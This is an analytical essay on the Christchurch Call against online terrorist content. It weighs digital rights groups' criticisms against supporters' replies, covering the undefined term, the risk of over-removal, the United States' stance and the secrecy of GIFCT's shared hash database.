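# Criticisms of the Christchurch Call and the replies of its backers

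## What the Christchurch Call asks of governments and companies

The Christchurch Call to Eliminate Terrorist and Violent Extremist Content Online (the Call) is a voluntary pledge that governments and technology companies adopted in Paris on 15 May 2019. Jacinda Ardern, then prime minister of New Zealand, and Emmanuel Macron, the president of France, led the effort. Two months earlier, a gunman had attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killing live on Facebook. Governments and companies that sign the Call are known as its "supporters". Critics, many of them digital rights groups, object that the Call never defines the material it aims to eliminate, endangers lawful speech, relies on a secretive industry database, has no means of enforcement and has no proven effect.

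### The attack and its spread online

On 15 March 2019 a white nationalist shot dead 51 people and injured 40 more during Friday prayer. The New Zealand policy researcher David Bromell recounts in *The Christchurch Call* that the man first uploaded a manifesto to seven file-sharing websites and posted the links on Facebook. He then livestreamed the first 17 minutes of the attack on Facebook.

Within days of the attack, Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of product management, published the company's figures in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* (Rosen, 2019). The video had fewer than 200 views during the live broadcast and about 4,000 in all before Facebook took it down. The first user report came 29 minutes after the stream began and 12 minutes after it ended, and Facebook acted only after the New Zealand police contacted the company. Its detection software had missed the video.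 Rosen explained that such software learns from thousands of examples, and that footage of this kind is rare and looks similar to a video game.

Copies did far more to spread the footage than the original did. Before Facebook knew of the video, a user of the message board 8chan had posted a link to a copy on a file-sharing site. In the first 24 hours, Facebook blocked more than 1.2 million copies at upload and removed about 300,000 more after users had posted them, so roughly one copy in five got past the first check. Rosen did not say how many people watched those. He counted more than 800 visually distinct versions. Some people had edited the video to evade detection, but many had filmed a television or recorded a screen, and news channels had also broadcast the footage. Facebook banned all of it, including news excerpts and posts meant to raise awareness, although Rosen acknowledged that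 some people had shared the video to denounce the violence.

### The text and its three parts

The official text of the Christchurch Call is three pages long and contains 25 commitments. Governments make five, companies (the "online service providers") make seven, and the two groups make thirteen jointly.

The governments' firmest promise is to "ensure effective enforcement of applicable laws" against producing or spreading terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC). This covers only "applicable" laws, so a state without such a law has nothing to enforce and has not promised to pass one. Governments also promise to "counter the drivers" of extremism through education, media literacy and the fight against inequality, to "encourage" ethical standards in the media, and to "support" frameworks for reporting on attacks, all without targets or dates. The loosest promise is to "consider appropriate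 action" to keep TVEC off online services, such as help for small providers, industry standards or regulation, so a government that considers a law and then drops it has still kept the promise.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, listed this last clause among the Call's weaknesses. It feared that "voluntary frameworks" would turn into opaque measures that undermine free expression. But it called the clause on education and inequality "a refreshing departure from the usual".

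Companies made more strongly worded commitments. They promise "transparent, specific measures seeking to prevent the upload" of TVEC and to stop it spreading, "including its immediate and permanent removal". This is the most demanding commitment in the document, but it only requires measures that *seek* to prevent upload and spread. "Immediate" is not defined in minutes or hours, and the clause makes exceptions for the needs of law enforcement and for user appeals. The tools are also optional, since the measures "may include" shared databases of hashes, short digital fingerprints for recognising copies of a file.

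Two of the companies' promises respond quite directly to the events of March 2019. One is to take "immediate, effective measures" against the misuse of livestreaming, including ways to identify content for review in real time. Just before the Paris meeting, Facebook introduced a rule that could bar users from Facebook Live for up to 30 days after a single serious violation. Access Now (2019), an international digital rights group, objected that Facebook had not specified which violations would count, and that a rule about live video did little about copies of the attack video, which had been harder to contain.

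Companies also promise to report regularly and publicly on how much terrorist and violent extremist content they find and remove, in a way that is "measurable and supported by clear methodology". This is the easiest promise for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a company has published a report. But the Call sets no common format, so different companies' figures may not be comparable.

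Companies also agree to review algorithms that may steer users towards TVEC and to "implement changes where this occurs", without having to disclose trade secrets. *Christchurch call* (2019), by the digital rights network EDRi (European Digital Rights), argues that the drafters left out the main problem, the companies' business model, to win their signatures. In EDRi's view, the system will go on promoting polarising and violent material because advertising revenue rises when people look at it. This criticism is partly unfair, since a company that fully honoured the algorithm clause would have to change what it recommends even if it lost revenue. However, the company does its own review and can keep much of the result private.

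The joint commitments mostly concern cooperation through research, help for smaller platforms and work with the police. In the weakest, signatories only "affirm our willingness" to keep working together and "acknowledge" that some of them may wish to act against a broader range of harmful content later. Loosely worded commitments sometimes still led to action. Governments and companies promised to "develop processes" for responding together after an attack, which "may require" a shared crisis protocol, and they had one within four months.

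The Christchurch Call is not legally binding. Its text describes its contents as "collective, voluntary commitments", and Club de Madrid, an association of former heads of state and government, called it a "non-binding effort" even when endorsing it. The Call sets no penalties or deadlines, provides for no inspector, and does not define terrorist and violent extremist content (TVEC).

It does contain a fair number of human rights safeguards:

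- Whatever signatories do must keep the internet free, open and secure, and must not come at the cost of human rights such as free expression.
- Governments must enforce their laws, and frame any new regulation, in line with international human rights law.
- Standards for covering attacks must leave room for responsible journalism.
- Companies must remove material and apply their own rules consistently with human rights.
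- Companies must offer an appeal to users whose posts they delete and to users whose uploads they refuse.
- Information-sharing must follow data protection and privacy rules, and any crisis protocol must be consistent with human rights protections.
- Governments and companies must avoid contributing to human rights harms, "directly or indirectly", and address those that occur.

Access Now thought this made the Call much better than the EU's draft regulation on terrorist content and an Australian law that exposed social media executives to criminal charges, both of which, in its view, ignored the effect on human rights. EDRi also recognised the safeguards but did not think they would work. It wanted a way to check whether companies had removed only illegal material, and it wanted police forces to publish their removal requests. The Call provides for neither. Companies hear appeals against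 their own decisions, and although they promise to report what they remove, governments do not promise to report what they ask companies to remove.

### Who signed and who runs it

The Spinoff's *The Christchurch call* (2019) lists the initial signatories as seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies: Amazon, Dailymotion, Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Qwant, Twitter and YouTube. Nine of the countries adopted the Call at the Paris meeting: France, New Zealand, Canada, Indonesia, Ireland, Jordan, Norway, Senegal and the United Kingdom. The other eight, including Germany, India and Japan, signed without attending, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Christchurch Call adopted by many nations*.

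Most of the growth in government support came quickly. By September 2019 another 32 countries and international organisations had joined, bringing the total to 58 supporters, according to *Significant progress under Christchurch Call announced at UN Leaders Week*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT). The United States, which had declined to sign in 2019, joined two years later. MFAT's *Christchurch Call second anniversary* listed 55 governments and 10 companies in 2021, as well as the European Commission and two international organisations. Since then, most new supporters have been companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Discord and Vimeo joined in November 2023, according to Axios' *New Zealand's Ardern drafts AI in the fight against extremist content* (2023). The founding governments last published a count in May 2024, when Luxon was New Zealand's prime minister. Their *Joint Statement Of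 Christopher Luxon And Emmanuel Macron* listed 56 governments, 19 companies, 13 partner organisations and more than 50 civil society organisations.

Three bodies now support the work of the signatories. One is the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the industry's own organisation, which runs the shared hash database. According to GIFCT's *About* page, it was founded in 2017, before the Call, and its conversion into an independent non-profit was announced in September 2019 at an event that Ardern and Macron led. The Call's text had committed companies to "investing in and expanding" it. GIFCT (2026) counted 44 member companies in November, more than twice the number that had signed the Call by 2024.

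The Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN) brings together non-profit groups, academics and technical experts who advise supporters on carrying out the commitments. New Zealand and France managed a secretariat that did the daily work until mid-2024, when the Christchurch Call Foundation, a charity based in Wellington, took over. The foundation's chief executive, Paul Ash, had led the secretariat, and Ardern is the Call's patron.

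### The late consultation of civil society

The first criticism is that governments and companies settled the Call's text before civil society saw it, so the people best placed to spot its risks had no chance to change it.

The factual part of this criticism is well supported. In *Christchurch Call to Action Foundation Should Be Governed By Its Multistakeholder Community*, Farzaneh Badiei (2024), a former co-chair of CCAN, writes that the text came out of bilateral negotiations between governments and large technology companies. Civil society groups could comment once it was final, but the organisers permitted no changes. According to Access Now, civil society received the text two working days before Voices for Action, a meeting in Paris on 14 May, the day before the launch. The organisers wanted ideas on how to implement the Call and did not ask for views on its substance. They also held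 the meeting apart from the companies and governments, even though the text gave civil society jobs such as offering expert advice and helping users with appeals.

EDRi, which attended, reports that Ardern admitted consultation had been "sacrificed" so that the process could move fast and the launch could coincide with a technology conference and a meeting of G7 digital ministers. EDRi quotes only that word, but its account fits the other two.

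Accounts differ on who was missing from the Paris meeting. EDRi complained that it lacked anti-racism organisations and groups from the Global South. EFF, which was also there, recalled participants who worked against white supremacy and a preparatory paper by people from dozens of countries. Both say the invitation came too late. EFF added that the meeting fell during Ramadan, an awkward choice for an initiative created in response to the murder of Muslims at prayer.

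In Ardern's defence, she came to the meeting in person and discussed the groups' concerns with them for several hours, which EFF called "a rather unprecedented move, in our experience". According to Access Now, she had reportedly convened it over French objections. She also conceded one of the critics' larger points, that governments in a crisis use the tools they already have. In EFF's experience, those are often censorship and surveillance.

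Ardern also had reasons to want an agreement soon. Facebook was still finding material from the attack months later, 4.5 million pieces by the end of September 2019 according to Bromell. Bromell also links the livestream and manifesto to later attacks or plots in the United States, Germany, Norway and Singapore. But this urgency does not really explain why outsiders could not have read a draft in April, and the deadline EDRi describes came from a conference schedule.

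The more lasting reply was the Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN). Supporters met in New York in September 2019, and a statement carried by Scoop lists the network as one of three results of the meeting, along with the overhaul of GIFCT and the crisis response protocol. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech, a harsh critic, gave New Zealand credit for the network. Its *Withdrawal from Christchurch Call Advisory Network (CCAN)* (2023) announced that the project was leaving after a dispute over an evaluation, but also wrote that New Zealand had "responded admirably" to the complaints of 2019. In *The Christchurch Call Leaders Summit 20 September 2022*, CCAN's co-chairs, Badii, Rahman and Vaughan, found that leaders at the summit had treated civil society as an equal, though the co-chairs still had to ask for a part in the decisions.

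The Foundation now rests much of its case on the principle that the critics invoked. Ash (2026), in *Why Multistakeholder Action Matters More than Ever for Trust & Safety*, argues that progress tends to come when governments, companies and civil society work through their disagreements together, and offers the crisis response protocol as a leading example. The drafting of the Call did not meet that standard. CCAN gave civil society a voice in how supporters carry out the commitments, but it came too late to affect the commitments themselves, which Luxon and Macron still counted as 25 in 2024. At the Paris meeting, civil society groups had objected to upload filters, software that checks a file before publication and can block it. EFF and Access Now were also asking who would decide what counts as terrorism or violent extremism, but the text published the day after the meeting did not answer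 that question.

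## The missing definition and the risk to lawful speech

Many critics expect the Christchurch Call to cause over-removal, meaning that companies will delete or block lawful material along with terrorist material. Their argument has four steps:

1. The Call does not define TVEC.
2. Companies, police forces and governments therefore decide what the term covers.
3. Upload filters block material before anyone has judged its context.
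4. Lawful speech will therefore disappear too.

EFF, EDRi and Access Now made similar arguments in May 2019. The fullest legal version is *Why the Christchurch Call to Remove Online Terror Content Triggers Free Speech Concerns* (2019), published by Just Security, an American website on security law.

### Who decides what counts as extremist

Nobody disputes that the Call leaves "terrorist and violent extremist content" undefined. Just Security called this a "threshold problem that taints the rest of the text", because the term could cover the work of journalists and dissidents and because the Call does not require that the content be likely to cause harm.

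The best defence of the omission came from a digital rights group that welcomed most of the Call. In *The Christchurch Call: our thoughts*, Global Partners Digital (2019) pointed out that there is no universally agreed definition of terrorism or extremism, and that the Call was not the right forum for writing one. The group still listed the omission first among the Call's faults, because governments across the world use these labels against opponents and minorities. It thought the text could at least have warned against misusing the terms to restrict legitimate speech. Access Now wanted the Call to ask governments for clear and limited definitions in any related policy or regulation. Either sentence would have fitted into the three-page document without requiring governments to agree on what terrorism is, so the lack of an agreed definition does not explain why the Call sets no limits on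 the term.

EDRi argued that without a definition, police and companies can use their own discretion, which invites arbitrary action against activists and legitimate dissent. EFF added that companies regularly use "blunt measures" to decide what terrorism is. Just Security objected that companies would make judgements that belong to governments, without court oversight.

Gillespie (2019) gives a weaker example in *To Fight 'Extremism,' Journalists Are Praising Online Censorship*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason. Gillespie noted that Facebook had recently banned the preacher Louis Farrakhan and the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, and concluded that the Call's signatories treat rants the same way as livestreams of mass shootings. But Facebook banned both men under its own rules before it signed the Call, so the bans show how much discretion a company has even without the Call.

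Ardern publicly stressed that the Call was voluntary. Her New York Times article of May 2019, quoted in Euronews' *White House says it won't sign international agreement* (2019), described a voluntary framework that "commits signatories to counter the drivers of terrorism" and to prevent uploads. According to MFAT, she told leaders at the United Nations that September that she did not want another country to be left "scrambling to respond to and remove livestreamed hate", as New Zealand had been. These are good reasons for acting together after an attack, but they do not answer the charge of censorship, because voluntary membership protects companies from compulsion without giving the users whose posts they block any say.

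The Call's voluntary approach has one advantage for free speech. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* compares it with a 2017 German law that gives companies 24 hours to remove "evidently illegal" content once they know of it, with fines of up to 50 million euros. Such fines give companies good reason to delete whatever they are unsure about, whereas under the Call they can refuse a dubious request without penalty. But the response also warns that the Call could become the basis for binding laws, and that some governments could label dissidents terrorists and use the Call to press companies to remove them.

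Backers can also cite the promise that companies will publish their rules and the consequences of breaking them. EFF welcomed this, and Global Partners Digital thought it might improve the protection of free expression. Clear rules let users know what is allowed, although companies still write them.

A related dispute concerns which companies the Call covers. New Zealand told civil society that it was aiming at social media, but the text uses the term "online service providers", which could include the firms that connect people to the internet. EFF considered this a practical danger because New Zealand's internet providers had blocked whole sites such as 8chan after the attack, without a legal order. Blocking a site also blocks every lawful post on it. The clause on preventing uploads is narrower than EFF's criticism suggests, since it refers only to "social media and similar content-sharing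 services", but other company commitments have no such limit.

### What filters and appeals can do

Critics differ on how bad upload filters are. EFF called them "inherently inconsistent with fundamental freedoms". Access Now accepted that some content is plainly unacceptable, but said that most cases need a person to weigh the context and companies should use automated systems only in limited circumstances. EDRi quoted the European Commission's acknowledgement that "biases and inherent errors and discrimination can lead to erroneous decisions".

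Access Now's position is more convincing. Software that looks for copies of a known video needs to do little more than recognise it, but software that looks for unfamiliar extremist material has to work out what a post means, and a sermon, a satire and a recruitment speech may use the same words. Even with a known video, the purpose of sharing it can matter, as it did when people posted the Christchurch footage to condemn it.

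The Call's main safeguard here is the right to appeal, which can correct a mistake only after the filter has acted. The delay may not matter much for a family photograph, but a report on a protest may be useless a week later.

The companies' promised reports on removals are of limited help, because a company could publish them in full without saying how many lawful posts it had deleted by mistake. At the launch, five of the companies also issued their own nine-point plan. Techdirt's *Governments And Internet Companies Agree On Questionable Voluntary Pact On Extremist Content* quotes Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who saw no clear commitment in the plan to check whether moderation silences some groups more than others. Global Partners Digital noted that the plan never mentions human rights standards, although the Call does so repeatedly.

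Companies are certain to remove some lawful posts, because no person or program can sort millions of posts without error. The Call's stated aim, to "eliminate" terrorist and violent extremist content online, makes the problem worse. Bromell (2021), in *The terrorist attack on Christchurch mosques and the Christchurch Call*, argues that governments could do this only through draconian censorship, though he adds that this is no excuse for doing nothing. It is still unclear how much lawful speech companies remove and how often users get it back.

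### News reports, war crimes evidence and dissent

The status of the same footage can vary greatly between signatory countries. In Britain, MailOnline, The Sun and the Daily Mirror used parts of the Christchurch video, according to Bromell, and so did five Australian broadcasters. Australia's media regulator investigated and decided that finding individual breaches would achieve little. In New Zealand, the censor's office banned the video three days after the attack. Gillespie reports that knowingly possessing it can bring up to ten years in prison, and distributing it up to 14.

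The Call's protection for responsible journalism appears only among the governments' commitments. The companies' clause on preventing uploads has no such exception, only a general duty to respect human rights. A filter that matches the killer's images may therefore also block a news programme that shows a few seconds of them. But Facebook removed such excerpts two months before the Call existed, so the removals support the critics' fear about companies more than their complaint about the pledge.

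EDRi warned that deleting footage can destroy unique proof of abuses by governments and armed groups, and mentioned Syria as an example. Suppose that fighters in the Syrian war film themselves killing prisoners and post the film as propaganda, and that an activist then reposts it as proof of a crime. Software that compares only images will treat both posts alike because the images are identical.

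The exception for law enforcement in the Call's removal clause may lead a company to keep a copy for the police, but it does not mention archivists or human rights investigators. An appeal helps only if the person who posted the film is alive, free and able to use the account. The critics' reasoning here is sound, but EDRi gave no figures for lost evidence. The Call was only a week old when EDRi wrote, so its Syrian examples must be from before the Call.

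The safeguards look weakest for dissent. EFF named Jordan and Spain as signatories that had used anti-terrorism measures to silence speech, and Access Now reported that Jordan had prosecuted journalists under its terrorism laws for criticising the government. Jordan was also a prominent supporter of the Call, and King Abdullah co-hosted its September 2019 meeting at the United Nations.

Just Security extended the point to Western Europe. France prosecutes "apology" for terrorism, which covers favourable remarks about terrorists or their acts even when the speaker does not incite violence. Spain and the United Kingdom have laws against the "glorification" of terrorism. In 2016 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and regional experts jointly expressed alarm at such vague offences.

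The Call's human rights safeguard does little about such laws. If a law violates international human rights law, a government cannot both enforce it and respect that standard, and the Call leaves the choice to the government that passed the law. Just Security predicted that signatories would continue and expand such laws, but the laws it listed were older than the Call. The Call gives governments no new power to prosecute anyone, but it may make their requests to companies look more respectable.

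### Why the United States refused and later joined

The best-known refusal to sign came from the United States in May 2019, although it supported the Call's aims. The White House said it would keep acting against terrorist content while respecting freedom of expression and of the press. Newsweek's *White House Won't Sign Call to Confront Online Extremism* quotes the administration's view that "the best tool to defeat terrorist speech" is productive speech.

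A voluntary pledge cannot override the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States. But Just Security explains that the United States has long refused to promise anything the First Amendment forbids, or to ask it of other countries, even in documents without legal force. Washington would be acting in bad faith if it made a promise it knew it could not keep, and would weaken its own efforts to promote free speech abroad. In 2009 it stayed away from a world conference on racism partly for this reason, and in 2016 it voted against a UN resolution on the glorification of Nazism.

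Just Security then compared the Call with what American law allows. The government may ban incitement to imminent violence and genuine threats, but "terrorist and violent extremist content" appears to be a much wider category. The First Amendment binds only the government, so companies may delete lawful posts, but the government would run into constitutional trouble if it helped them. Under the Call, governments and companies work together to prevent uploads, which raises the problem of prior restraint, the suppression of speech before publication. They would also redirect users away from extremist material, so the government would be interfering with what people read and watch.

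James Grimmelmann, a law professor quoted in Techdirt, worried about informal pressure. He wanted governments to act through laws that give clear notice rather than through "vague exhortations that can easily turn into veiled threats".

A former State Department lawyer found the United States' refusal to sign baffling. In Just Security's *Christchurch Calls and Washington Isn't Answering* (2019), the lawyer pointed out that signing would not have obliged the country to do anything, because governments only had to "consider appropriate action". The United States had also backed a 2005 UN Security Council resolution on incitement to terrorism, after Britain softened the text to meet American concerns. The lawyer suspected that the White House was less interested in fighting right-wing terrorism than Islamist terrorism. Some who defended the refusal on principle also doubted the administration's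 sincerity.

The lawyer is right that signing the Call carried little legal risk. But the argument relies on the Call's loosest clause, while Just Security objected to the joint promises to eliminate content that American law may protect.

The United States joined on 7 May 2021, under President Biden, and avoided the problem by adding a reservation. *Statement by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (Psaki, 2021) praised the Call's language on human rights but said the country would take no steps that violated the First Amendment's protections of speech and association or "reasonable expectations of privacy". The United States had long attached similar conditions to human rights treaties, so it could probably have done the same in 2019. The reservation restrains only the American government, and companies and other signatories still face the same undefined term.

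The American position in 2026 is less clear. In January the White House's *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Counterterrorism Forum. The Call is not on the list, but this is weak evidence of continued support, because the order dealt with organisations and treaties and the Call is a voluntary pledge.

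The government has been using the word "terrorism" more widely. In an article that Techdirt republished in July 2026, Melinda Haas describes a wave of terrorism prosecutions against left-wing protesters, based on a presidential security directive. Haas does not discuss the Call, but the prosecutions illustrate a risk of leaving the term undefined. A new government can change what it treats as terrorism without amending the pledge.

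### Complaints about removals during the Gaza war

More recent evidence of over-removal concerns how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, handled posts about the war in Gaza. According to Global Voices' *Tech giants criticized for silencing Pro-Palestinian narratives* (2024), a coalition including Oxfam and Access Now complained in October 2023 that platforms such as Meta misread Arabic posts as violent when they only criticised Israeli policies. Hebrew posts that incited violence against Palestinians frequently escaped scrutiny. A year later, in *Israel and Palestine* (2024), the free expression group ARTICLE 19 and 11 other organisations told Meta that the problem persisted.

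In *Christchurch Call Signatories Must Live Up To Their Commitments to Human Rights* (2024), Kayyali, a founding co-chair of the advisory network CCAN writing in a personal capacity, connected these complaints to the Call, arguing that Meta and other signatories were acting against its commitment to human rights. A neutral outside review and some of Meta's own employees had also criticised the company's moderation. Kayyali warned that mass removal was especially harmful because international courts increasingly rely on material that ordinary users post. CCAN itself issued a broader statement about conduct by governments, technology companies and others that was "inconsistent with the commitments of the Christchurch Call" (quoted in CPN-PREV, *Christchurch Call Advisory Network's Public Statement Marking One Year of War*, 2024).

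These complaints suggest that a company can sign the Call and still remove a lot of lawful speech, but they do not show that the Call caused the removals. Kayyali gives no count of wrongful removals and suggests bias against Palestinians and too little investment in Arabic-language moderation as possible causes. Platforms also made the opposite mistake, leaving up posts that directly incited violence in the West Bank even after civil society groups had reported them.

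The complaints are stronger evidence against the claim that the Call's safeguards protect users. In 2019 Meta promised to enforce its rules in a way consistent with human rights and to offer efficient appeals. Five years later, members of the Call's own advisory network were still asking it to do so. Kayyali also wanted more transparency, because outsiders were learning about the companies' conduct from whistleblowers.

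## Secrecy in the industry's shared database of terrorist files

GIFCT's members use a shared hash database to warn one another about terrorist files. Critics object that nobody outside the industry can check what companies have put in it.

The database and GIFCT are both older than the Call. Kramer (2022), in *The terrorism database big platforms rely on*, names Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube as the founders of both. The governments that signed the Call are therefore not responsible for the database's original design, but the Call encouraged companies to expand a system that no outsider had examined.

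### How companies match files

GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes the process roughly as follows:

1. A member company finds a file on its service that it considers terrorist or violent extremist.
2. It computes the file's hash and labels it by type of content. If the file meets GIFCT's criteria, the hash goes into the database. The file and the user's details stay with the company.
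3. When someone uploads a file to another member's service, that company computes a hash for the upload and looks for a match.
4. If it finds one, a person reviews the upload and the company applies its own rules.

GIFCT does not require human review. It says on its database page that it does not dictate how members use the hashes or moderate content.

The database holds both exact and perceptual hashes. An exact (or "cryptographic") hash matches only identical files. It is precise but easy to evade, because any change to the file produces a completely different hash. A perceptual hash also matches near-copies, because similar pictures produce similar hashes. To make one, a company shrinks the picture to a standard size, turns it black and white and applies a formula that captures its broad pattern of light and dark. Thorley (2023), writing as GIFCT's director of technology in *Advances in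 Hashing for Counterterrorism*, says that perceptual hashes catch more versions of a file but are somewhat less precise, and that companies can adjust how strict they are. Hundreds of versions of the Christchurch video were in circulation, so exact hashes alone would have been of little use.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of the method. Suppose that a perceptual hash is a string of 64 ones and zeros, and that a company counts two videos as a match if their hashes differ in at most 10 of the 64 positions. Another member has listed a propaganda clip in which fighters shoot a prisoner. Five people then upload videos:

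| Upload | Positions that differ | Match at a threshold of 10? | Match at a threshold of 5? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activist's unaltered copy, posted as evidence of a crime | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Sympathiser's blurry copy | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| News broadcast of the clip, with the channel's logo | 8 | Yes | No |
| Sympathiser's copy with a decorative border | 9 | Yes | No |
| Unrelated cookery video | 31 | No | No |

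Lowering the threshold to 5 lets through the news broadcast, but also the copy with the border, and it still catches the activist's upload. No threshold can sort these uploads by purpose, because the company computes the hash from the pictures alone. A reviewer who read the caption and looked at the account probably could, so a lot depends on whether the company employs one.

### What the database contains

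At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes. Many are for slightly different versions of the same item, and GIFCT puts the number of distinct items at about 408,000: 329,000 images, 79,000 videos and 200 texts. The Christchurch attack accounts for 90,772 hashes.

GIFCT had 39 members at that point and 44 by November 2026, but members do not have to use the database. The report for 2025 lists 23 companies and services that were using the database or connecting to it. TikTok, Snap and Roblox joined GIFCT that year. X, which helped found GIFCT as Twitter, left to concentrate on its internal safety work.

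The criteria for inclusion have widened. At first, companies could list only images and videos from groups on a UN sanctions list, mostly Islamist organisations. After Christchurch, GIFCT added footage that attackers film or stream. In 2021 it decided to add attackers' manifestos, branded propaganda publications and links. Culliford (2021) reported that GIFCT would also draw on lists from Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of English-speaking countries, to cover groups such as the Proud Boys.

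GIFCT publishes these criteria, so the database, unlike the Call, has a written account of what it is meant to detect. GIFCT (2022) noted that the criteria can be narrower than members' own policies and that they exclude bystanders' footage of an attack. Publishing them is a good answer to the complaint that nobody knows the rules, although a correctly listed file can still match a news report.

Some of the criteria also leave much room for judgement. About 92% of the hashes carry a label for the type of behaviour, and three quarters of those labels are for "glorification of terrorist acts", which includes praising or condoning an attack after the fact. Only about 2% are for imminent, credible threats. UN and regional experts had criticised glorification offences in national laws as vague. An outsider cannot tell from the glorification label alone whether a file is a brutal propaganda film,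 though it may well be one.

### The charge of a "content cartel"

EFF criticised opaque voluntary frameworks in May 2019, using the hash database as its example. Two writers developed the argument in 2020. The legal scholar evelyn douek called GIFCT a "content cartel" in *The Rise of Content Cartels*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, and urged more transparency and accountability when companies make removal decisions together. Emma Llansó, who had earlier criticised the companies' nine-point plan, warned in Techdirt that sharing knowledge about moderation could become a back door to censorship across platforms.

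The comparison with a cartel is only partly fair. A price cartel binds its members to one price, whereas GIFCT's members can ignore a match in the database. But like a cartel's members, they are competitors who coordinate where their customers can't see it.

The most basic criticism is that outsiders cannot inspect the entries. Only GIFCT and members that have signed an information-sharing agreement have access. A leaked copy would not help much, because a hash is just a number computed from a file. In 2022 GIFCT acknowledged that even its own staff could not see the source files. The company that listed a file may since have deleted it, as privacy law can require, but GIFCT's policy at the time was generally to keep the hash. Nobody can check whether such an entry belongs in the database until someone uploads the same file again.

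A mistake by one company can also spread to others. GIFCT's 2022 report gives the example of a music video that was "not violent, graphic, or explicit". Another company queried the video's two hashes, and the company that had added them took them out. Members can correct such mistakes, but only if somebody notices them. At the end of 2025 members had given feedback on only about 2% of hashes. Most of it was favourable, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of the whole database because, as GIFCT cautioned in 2022, members do not give feedback on a representative sample.

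Users are less likely than companies to notice a mistake. The Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), a summary of a discussion among members of an alliance of companies and rights groups, warns that people whose posts or accounts are affected may receive no explanation and have no recourse. Even if a user appeals successfully and one company restores the post, the hash can stay in the database and keep matching the same video elsewhere.

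The last worry is that governments may informally influence what goes into the database. They cannot access it or add hashes, but they can suggest material to GIFCT or to a member company, and they have had seats on GIFCT's advisory committee. GIFCT said in 2022 that no government had formally asked it for data or access over the previous year. Neither that statement nor its database statistics for 2024 and 2025 show how often officials suggested entries, so outsiders cannot confirm or rule out informal influence.

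### GIFCT's reform and the human rights assessment

New Zealand counts the overhaul of GIFCT, which changed how the database is run, among the Call's achievements. GIFCT became an independent non-profit with its own staff in 2020, but Facebook continued to host the database. In 2022 GIFCT took over management of the database from Meta and required every user to sign a new agreement. Of the 14 companies with access in July 2021, five lost it. These five had never joined GIFCT, so they had never had to meet its membership criteria, which include a public commitment to human rights and a way for users to appeal.

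GIFCT is independent of any single company, but the industry still governs it. Its operating board consists of the founding companies and, since 2026, Discord and Twitch, which the members elected. Academics, civil society and governments only advise.

The most thorough outside look at GIFCT is *Human Rights Assessment* (Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan, 2021), by the non-profit consultancy BSR (Business for Social Responsibility). BSR interviewed or heard from about 40 people and organisations besides the member companies. GIFCT paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. The assessment looked mainly at future risks and did not test the entries in the database.

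Its authors accepted much of the critics' case. They found that people outside GIFCT did not understand the database well, which had produced "myths and misunderstandings", and that it could lead companies to remove too much. Among their 47 recommendations were these:

- A person should review every file before a company adds its hash.
- Companies that use the database should offer adequate appeals.
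- The database could automatically block hashes that several members dispute, since only the contributing company could delete one.
- Any entry that a government suggested should carry a label, and GIFCT should publish the number of such suggestions.
- Companies should report how many posts they remove after a match and how many users win their appeals.
- Outsiders should review the entries every year and publish the results.

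GIFCT published the assessment in full and welcomed it. Its executive director, Rasmussen (2021), replied in *HRIA Response Letter* that GIFCT's membership guidelines now emphasised that companies using the database must have an adequate appeals mechanism. By the end of 2022, GIFCT had also adopted a human rights policy and a code of conduct for the database, and had begun publishing far more detailed statistics.

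The recommendations on how companies use the database fared worse. In 2022 GIFCT postponed the plan to develop measures of use with outside groups, leaving its board and advisers to consider it the next year. Thorley conceded in 2023 that counting hashes was not enough to show the database's effect on terrorism or on human rights. The database statistics for 2025 are still mostly counts of hashes, labels and items. They do not show how many posts companies blocked because of a match, or how many of those they later restored. Critics of over-removal and backers who want to show that the harm is small need these figures most.

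### How much members' freedom protects users

GIFCT usually answers the charge of censorship by saying that it removes nothing, which is true. Adding a hash triggers no automatic action on another service, and each company decides what to do about a match. Two companies can therefore treat the same news clip differently.

How much the freedom to disagree with a match protects users depends on the company. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that large companies regarded the database mainly as a source of tips to supplement their own, much bigger efforts, while smaller companies said it played a very significant part in how much they removed. According to the Global Network Initiative's summary, small platforms also have less capacity to review the content that matches flag. A company with three moderators may not have time to look at every match in context, even though it is free to do so.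 The freedom to disagree therefore protects users least at the companies that rely most on the database, and GIFCT has been recruiting smaller platforms since 2019.

Small companies also gain the most from sharing, since they cannot afford to track down propaganda on their own. One participant in the Global Network Initiative's discussion thought the human rights risks of not using such tools were probably larger than those of using them. Most of the criticism is compatible with that view, because a company could keep using the database while outsiders checked it.

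### Whether any outsider has audited the entries

No outsider is known to have audited the files behind the hashes, although Allison-Hope and colleagues found near-consensus in 2021 that someone should. The closest thing so far came in 2022, when GIFCT asked several members to randomly sample hashes they had added themselves. They reported no significant errors, though a very small number of hashes had the wrong label and even fewer did not meet the criteria. The result is mildly reassuring, but the companies were checking their own work, and GIFCT published neither the size of the samples nor the number of errors.

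Researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, led a second review in 2024. According to GIFCT (2025), they worked with member companies and experts from six government and civil society organisations to examine the database's criteria, use and effectiveness. GIFCT promised to carry out the review's recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. It does not describe the review as an inspection of the listed files.

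There are reasonable arguments for keeping the database closed to the public. Possessing terrorist material is illegal in many countries, and American law lets companies keep most removed content for only 90 days. A central archive would be a target for hackers. Publishing the hashes could also be risky. Thorley mentioned signs that AI systems could rebuild pictures from some types of hash, though GIFCT maintains that nobody can do so. In an assessment of Lantern, a similar scheme for protecting children, BSR warned that openness could help offenders manipulate the system and tempt governments to demand users' data.

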